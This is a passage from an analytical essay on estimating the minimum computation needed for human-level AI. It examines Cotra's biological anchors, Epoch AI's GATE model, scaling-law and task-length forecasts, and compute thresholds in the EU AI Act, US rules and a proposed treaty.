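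The genome limits what evolution could have optimised. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify $10^{14}$ synapses one by one. Most of the brain's detailed wiring must therefore come from growth and learning. In a published discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo lists this "genetic bottleneck" among the reasons why human brains are badly optimised for scientific research. One could argue the opposite, that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine a short set of instructions for learning. Either way, the genome's size limits only the length of the instructions, not the number of operations needed to carry them out.

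### A task that needs the whole brain

The brain would give a lower bound if its method for some task were close to the best possible and used most of the brain's resources. Carlsmith reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, expected at least some such tasks to exist, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

Byrnes quotes Christiano as saying in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's would be enough to play chess far better than a person, so chess cannot be a task for which the human brain is close to the minimum. Christiano also found it conceivable that a mind no more capable than a crow's, but designed for science, would beat people at science. The brain is most likely to be close to the minimum for older skills such as seeing and moving, which evolution has had much longer to refine. If Christiano is right about those skills, a machine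 that had to match people at everything would need roughly as much computation as the brain, while one that only did research might need far less.

Confirming this would take a lower bound for the task. Measurements of the brain can't supply one, and existing theorems are far too weak. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses deliver about $10^9$ bits per second. For a yes-or-no question about one second of that input, the best general circuit bound with a known constant, 3.1 gates per bit, would give a minimum of only about $3 \times 10^9$ gates, even if it applied to human vision.

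## What forecasters and rule-makers use in place of a lower bound

People who forecast human-level AI, and officials who decide which models or computers to regulate, need a figure for the required computation even if no one can prove one. Forecasters usually start from an amount that seems to be enough, then assume how fast better methods will reduce it. They also assume a level at which the reductions will stop, and use that level in place of a lower bound.

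### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then how much a developer could buy in each later year.

Her estimates use six comparisons with biology, or anchors. Two of them count the computation done by a brain growing up and by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. The other four assume a model that runs on about as much computation as a brain, and estimate how much data it would need. For these, the training computation is

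$$F \times H \times D,$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per subjective second, the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in a second. $H$ is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped, and $D$ is the number of such trials. Cotra set $F$ at about $10^{16}$, ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for the shortcomings of 2020 designs.

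The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. Guessing the next word gives feedback within a second, while feedback on running a company might take years. Her medium range runs from 1,000 to a million seconds, with a midpoint of about nine hours, or $3 \times 10^4$ seconds. At that midpoint, her median of $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP for this range implies about $10^{14}$ trials.

The table shows her medians and how far she expected better algorithms to lower them. The weights come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, and the remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

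| Anchor | Weight | Median with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Time for algorithms to halve it | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | $10^{28}$ | 3.5 years | $10^{26}$ |
| Short horizon | 15% | $10^{31}$ | 3 years | $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Genome | 10% | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 3 years | $3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Medium horizon | 30% | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2 years | $3 \times 10^{31}$ |
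| Long horizon | 20% | $10^{38}$ | 2 years | $10^{34}$ |
| Evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ | 2 years | $10^{36}$ |

The last column works like a set of lower bounds, but it reflects Cotra's judgement that algorithms could improve by two to five orders of magnitude in total, not a theorem or measurement.

The medium-horizon anchor illustrates how this judgement affects a forecast. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost \$1 billion in 2025, when a dollar would buy $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. If that economy grows by 3 percent a year, spending reaches its limit in about 2042, at roughly \$400 billion. The next table gives the year in which a developer can first afford the anchor's median requirement, for three caps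 on total algorithmic progress and two rates of progress since 2020.

| Largest total reduction | Lowest requirement (FLOP) | Requirement halves every two years | Requirement falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 2059 | 2059 |
| 1,000-fold (Cotra's cap) | $3 \times 10^{31}$ | 2044 | 2044 |
| 100,000-fold | $3 \times 10^{29}$ | 2042 | 2036 |

At Cotra's rate, lowering the cap 100-fold delays the date by 15 years, while raising it 100-fold brings the date forward by only two. Without a cap, algorithms would improve about 2,000-fold by 2042, only twice what hers allows, so raising it hardly matters. At the faster rate, algorithms reach the 1,000-fold cap in 2026, and faster progress then makes no difference to the date unless the cap rises too.

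### What happened to the forecast

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050 until 2022, when she moved it to 2040. *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released her draft, had described the estimates as "very much in flux". One commenter there defended the framework as assuming very little, since anyone who disagrees with a number can enter another.

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the forecast with what had happened since. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of her model in 2023, had expected effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by software efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year. It had grown 10.7-fold a year. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which had been threefold a year instead of the expected rate of about 1.3-fold. With the newer figures, Davidson's model predicts human-level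 AI in 2030 instead of 2043.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the original forecast close to current ones. That seems wrong for at least the medium-horizon anchor, because the cap would have prevented the correction from having that effect. Threefold yearly progress would have used up the 100-fold allowance for the lifetime anchor by 2024, although Cotra meant it to last until 2100. The measured rate comes from existing language models, so it may not apply to a transformative one. But it suggests that her caps were too low, or at least that nobody had good reason to rely on them.

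The anchors are more useful for estimating when computation will stop being the obstacle. The blog Cold Takes points out that, if the assumed trends continue, developers will go this century from having too little computation to run a brain-sized model to having more than even quite conservative estimates require. That argument doesn't need a minimum, but it does assume that the high estimates are sufficient, which *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* questions for the evolution anchor. Nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains one capable of general intelligence and is also small enough to search, and having as much computation as evolution used would not help a developer searching among the wrong designs.

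### How an estimate of what is enough became a minimum

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of automation that has an explicit entry for minimum computation. It divides all work into tasks numbered from 0 (the easiest to automate) to 1 (the hardest). Once AI systems have had enough training to do task $i$ efficiently, replacing one worker at it takes

$$10^{15 + 9i}$$

effective FLOP per year by default. The model labels this the minimum runtime cost.

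The easy end comes from early networks for recognising characters, such as handwritten digits. At about a million operations per character, reading 20 characters a second for a year takes $6 \times 10^{14}$ operations, which *GATE* rounds up to $10^{15}$. The hard end comes from Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the brain, or about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP per year. *GATE* raises this to $10^{24}$ because "the brain is known to be highly efficient".

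Carlsmith estimated how much computation would probably be enough, not the minimum. *GATE* treats his figure as a measure of what the brain does, assumes that engineers will build something less efficient than the brain, and uses the result as the minimum for a machine. The brain's efficiency would support a minimum near $3 \times 10^{22}$ if no machine could beat it, but the remaining factor of 30 is a guess about future engineering.

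The change has a large effect on the model's output. By the model's estimate, the world had $10^{28}$ effective FLOP per year available for running AI systems at the start of 2025. If systems able to do the hardest task had existed, that would have supported 10,000 digital workers at $10^{24}$ FLOP per year each, or about 320,000 at Carlsmith's figure.

"Minimum" has a narrower meaning in the model than in complexity theory. It is the runtime computation required after developers have reduced it as far as longer training allows. This requirement is in effective FLOP, so better software reduces the number of actual operations. Under the model's default settings, software can become at most 10,000 times more efficient than in 2025. At that limit, the hardest task requires $10^{20}$ FLOP per year, or about $3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, which is 300 times less than Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

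*GATE* therefore gets its true floor by dividing one guess by another. Users can set the limit on software efficiency anywhere from 50 to 100,000,000. With the other defaults unchanged, the floor for the hardest task falls from $6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s at the lowest setting, over half of Carlsmith's figure, to $3 \times 10^8$ FLOP/s at the highest, about twice the speed of a Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer.

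*GATE* bases its training requirement directly on Cotra's work, assuming that a system able to do every task needs $10^{36.5}$ effective FLOP, with a range from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$. Her estimates were for the algorithms of 2020, but *GATE* measures software efficiency from 2025 and doesn't adjust for the years between. At threefold progress a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 243 over those five years.

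### How far software could improve

*GATE* argues that progress in software probably has a ceiling, because many standard algorithms already match a proven lower bound on their growth rate. But those bounds don't apply to human-level performance, so they can't show how high the ceiling is.

The model's documentation gives three rough arguments for the height of the ceiling. One is that a brain performs $10^{24}$ operations in its first 30 years, while Davidson's median for training human-level AI is $10^{36}$, which leaves room for 12 orders of magnitude of improvement. Another is that algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and will more likely than not improve by four more.

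The remaining argument uses Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that a network needs about $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ examples of dimension $d$ smoothly. *GATE* applies it to ImageNet with $d = 40$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the number of categories. Training then takes about $10^{11}$ FLOP, at six operations per parameter for each of 400 tokens per example. A leading network used $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, so there seems to be room for a reduction of ten orders of magnitude.

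However, $n$ in the theorem is the number of training examples, not categories. With the 1.28 million images in the usual training set, the same calculation gives about $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, and the room for improvement shrinks to a factor of 25,000. Even the corrected figure isn't a minimum for recognising objects, because EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet's accuracy with about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP of training, 13 times less. AlexNet was less accurate than the leading network, but the theorem has no requirement for accuracy on new images.

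The documentation calls the limit highly speculative, and gives the default as $10^4$ in one place and $10^5$ in another. Its effect on a forecast depends on the time span, because the model slows progress gradually. If $S$ is software efficiency relative to 2025, the model multiplies the growth rate of $S$ by

$$1 - \frac{\log S}{\log S_{\max}}.$$

Suppose that, without a limit, efficiency would keep doubling about once a year, the model's starting rate. It would then rise about 1,100-fold in ten years. With a limit of $10^4$ it would rise 135-fold, and with a limit of $10^8$ it would rise 340-fold. After 30 years, the increases under the two limits would be 3,900-fold and 280,000-fold. A forecaster who confused these two limits would therefore be off by a factor of about 2.5 after ten years, but by a factor of about 70 after 30 years.

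In a 2025 analysis of self-improving AI, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumed that another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of software progress would be possible after AI systems can do all AI research. Only the bottom of that range overlaps with the range in *GATE*.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats fitting a program to particular hardware, for example by keeping the chips busy, as a separate kind of software improvement. This kind has a clear upper limit. If chips run at 40 percent of their top speed, it can make them at most 2.5 times faster. But it speeds up the operations without changing how many the task needs, so the limit doesn't help find the minimum computation.

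### Extrapolating from performance

Some forecasts don't refer to the brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes its training requirement from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a language model's error from the computation used to train it. It combines this requirement with investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress.

The requirement depends on how long a model's writing must pass for a person's. If the model's average error per token exceeds the unavoidable minimum by $\epsilon$, in natural-log units, a perfect judge needs about $2.3/\epsilon$ tokens to become ten times more confident that a machine wrote the text. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 230 tokens. To pass for 23,000 tokens, about the length of a long report, the model has to reduce $\epsilon$ to 0.0001.

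In the scaling law behind the Chinchilla rule, $\epsilon$ falls roughly as the 0.15 power of training computation, so reducing $\epsilon$ 100-fold takes about $10^{13}$ times as much computation. If the exponent were 0.2, it would take $10^{10}$ times as much. A small error in the fitted exponent can therefore change the estimated requirement by a factor of 1,000.

This method also estimates how much computation is enough. If a perfect judge can't tell a model's reports from a person's, the model can presumably write reports as well as a person, but a model might do the same work and still be easy to identify as a model. The curve describes one family of networks, and a better design would have a different curve. The forecast therefore again needs a rate of algorithmic progress and an assumption about how long that rate will last.

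Other forecasters don't estimate the computation required. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In 2025 it found that this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, models would progress from tasks that take people a working day to tasks that take a working month in a little over two and a half years. Indices that combine many benchmarks into one scale allow similar projections. These methods need no minimum, but they assume that developers can keep affording the computation that further progress takes.

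Measurements of task length have also tested part of Cotra's framework. According to an Astral Codex Ten post, by early 2026 AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were close to handling day-long tasks. Her short-horizon anchor therefore looked too low for transformative AI, since models had passed that stage without transforming the world. The post also argues that a horizon of years is unnecessary, because people can usually divide long projects into shorter jobs.

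### Budgets that have already failed

The closest thing to direct evidence for a minimum is that people have tried certain amounts of computation without success. By Carlsmith's estimate, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations by the age of 32, but Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher. According to Epoch AI, she initially used about $10^{27}$ but found it too low because human-built devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones. The lower figure also implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would have produced transformative AI, but AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was not transformative.

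*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* applies the same reasoning to whole computers. It classes the Cray-1, which could perform 160 million FLOP/s and had 8 megabytes of memory, as probably safe. Home computers were about as powerful by the late 1990s, so almost any programmer since then has had access to that much computation, and nobody has built a general intelligence with it. The post adds that evolution hasn't produced one in a fruit fly, whose brain has about 50 million synapses.

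Failure is stronger evidence that a compute budget is too small when researchers would probably have succeeded with a sufficient budget. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that some program could turn a Cray-1 into a general intelligence. If researchers had a 90 percent chance of finding such a program by now, assuming it exists, their failure lowers that estimate to 9 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance of finding it, the estimate falls only to 47 percent.

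The argument is fairly strong for Cotra's purposes because she was asking about the algorithms of 2020, which researchers had tried. It is much weaker evidence about all possible algorithms. A good home computer in 1997 could probably have played chess at Kasparov's level with 2016 software, but nobody had written that software yet. The failure of every home chess program up to then was therefore weak evidence of the hardware's limits.

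### Training thresholds in law

Laws use computation to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and manage its risks. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law passed later that year also uses the $10^{26}$ threshold.

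The main argument for such thresholds is practical. A developer can calculate the training computation before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. More computation generally produces more capable models, and because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. A threshold used in this way only has to select models that deserve a closer look, not guarantee that every model below it is harmless.

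A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time, though. PaLM, trained in 2022 with about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, scored above 60 percent on MMLU. Two years later, Phi-3-mini did too, with about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, not counting any compute larger models used to write its training text. A compute threshold meant to cover every model at PaLM's level would have missed Phi-3-mini.

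Legislators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but this soon becomes impractical. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, one that took $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2024 will take about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ in 2030. According to *GATE*, one Nvidia H100 chip costs about \$30,000 and performs $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in a year at full speed. A threshold lowered to match would therefore apply to anyone who ran a single chip for five or six months.

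Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, 20,000 times the European threshold, will probably be feasible by 2030. If the threshold stays the same, it will cover many models far behind the leaders. The AI Act partly deals with both problems by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it.

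Developers can also move computation from training to inference, which these thresholds don't count. By default, *GATE* assumes that running a model with 100 times more computation improves performance about as much as training it with ten times more. On that assumption, a developer who stopped training at $10^{25}$ FLOP could match a model trained with $10^{26}$ on some tasks by running the model for longer. Inference can replace only so much training, but a factor of ten is well within the limit.

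### Caps on hardware and on research

The threshold in a treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI has to meet a higher standard than the thresholds in these laws, because any model below it must be safe. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* calls for a formula that would determine from a computer's design, speed, memory and running time whether it could support a dangerous AI, much as engineers can calculate how much uranium is safe to store in one place. Such a formula would contain a lower bound on the computation a dangerous AI needs.

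Without a lower bound, the post can only name extremes. It calls a Commodore 64, at 25,000 FLOP/s, almost certainly safe, and a leading supercomputer of 2023, at $6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, or 2.4 trillion times faster, almost certainly dangerous. A Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a playing card, falls between them, where the risk is unknown. People can also connect many permitted machines into one that exceeds the limit, so the post suggests setting any limit at least 1,000 times below the level believed to be safe.

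In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require monitoring of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The two limits are consistent, since 16 such chips running at full speed would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP.

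The draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms, because a cap on hardware alone would weaken every year. If the required computation kept falling to a third each year, a permitted run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could after five years achieve what took $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky has instead proposed shutting down large clusters of AI chips and continuing to lower the limit. That avoids policing research, but governments would eventually have to restrict computers that many people own.

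A research ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and large clusters of them use a lot of electricity. An algorithm can begin as a few pages of mathematics, and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from ordinary computer science. Supporters can reply that a partial ban would still slow progress and keep the hardware limit effective for longer. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because nobody knows how far the required computation would fall without the ban.
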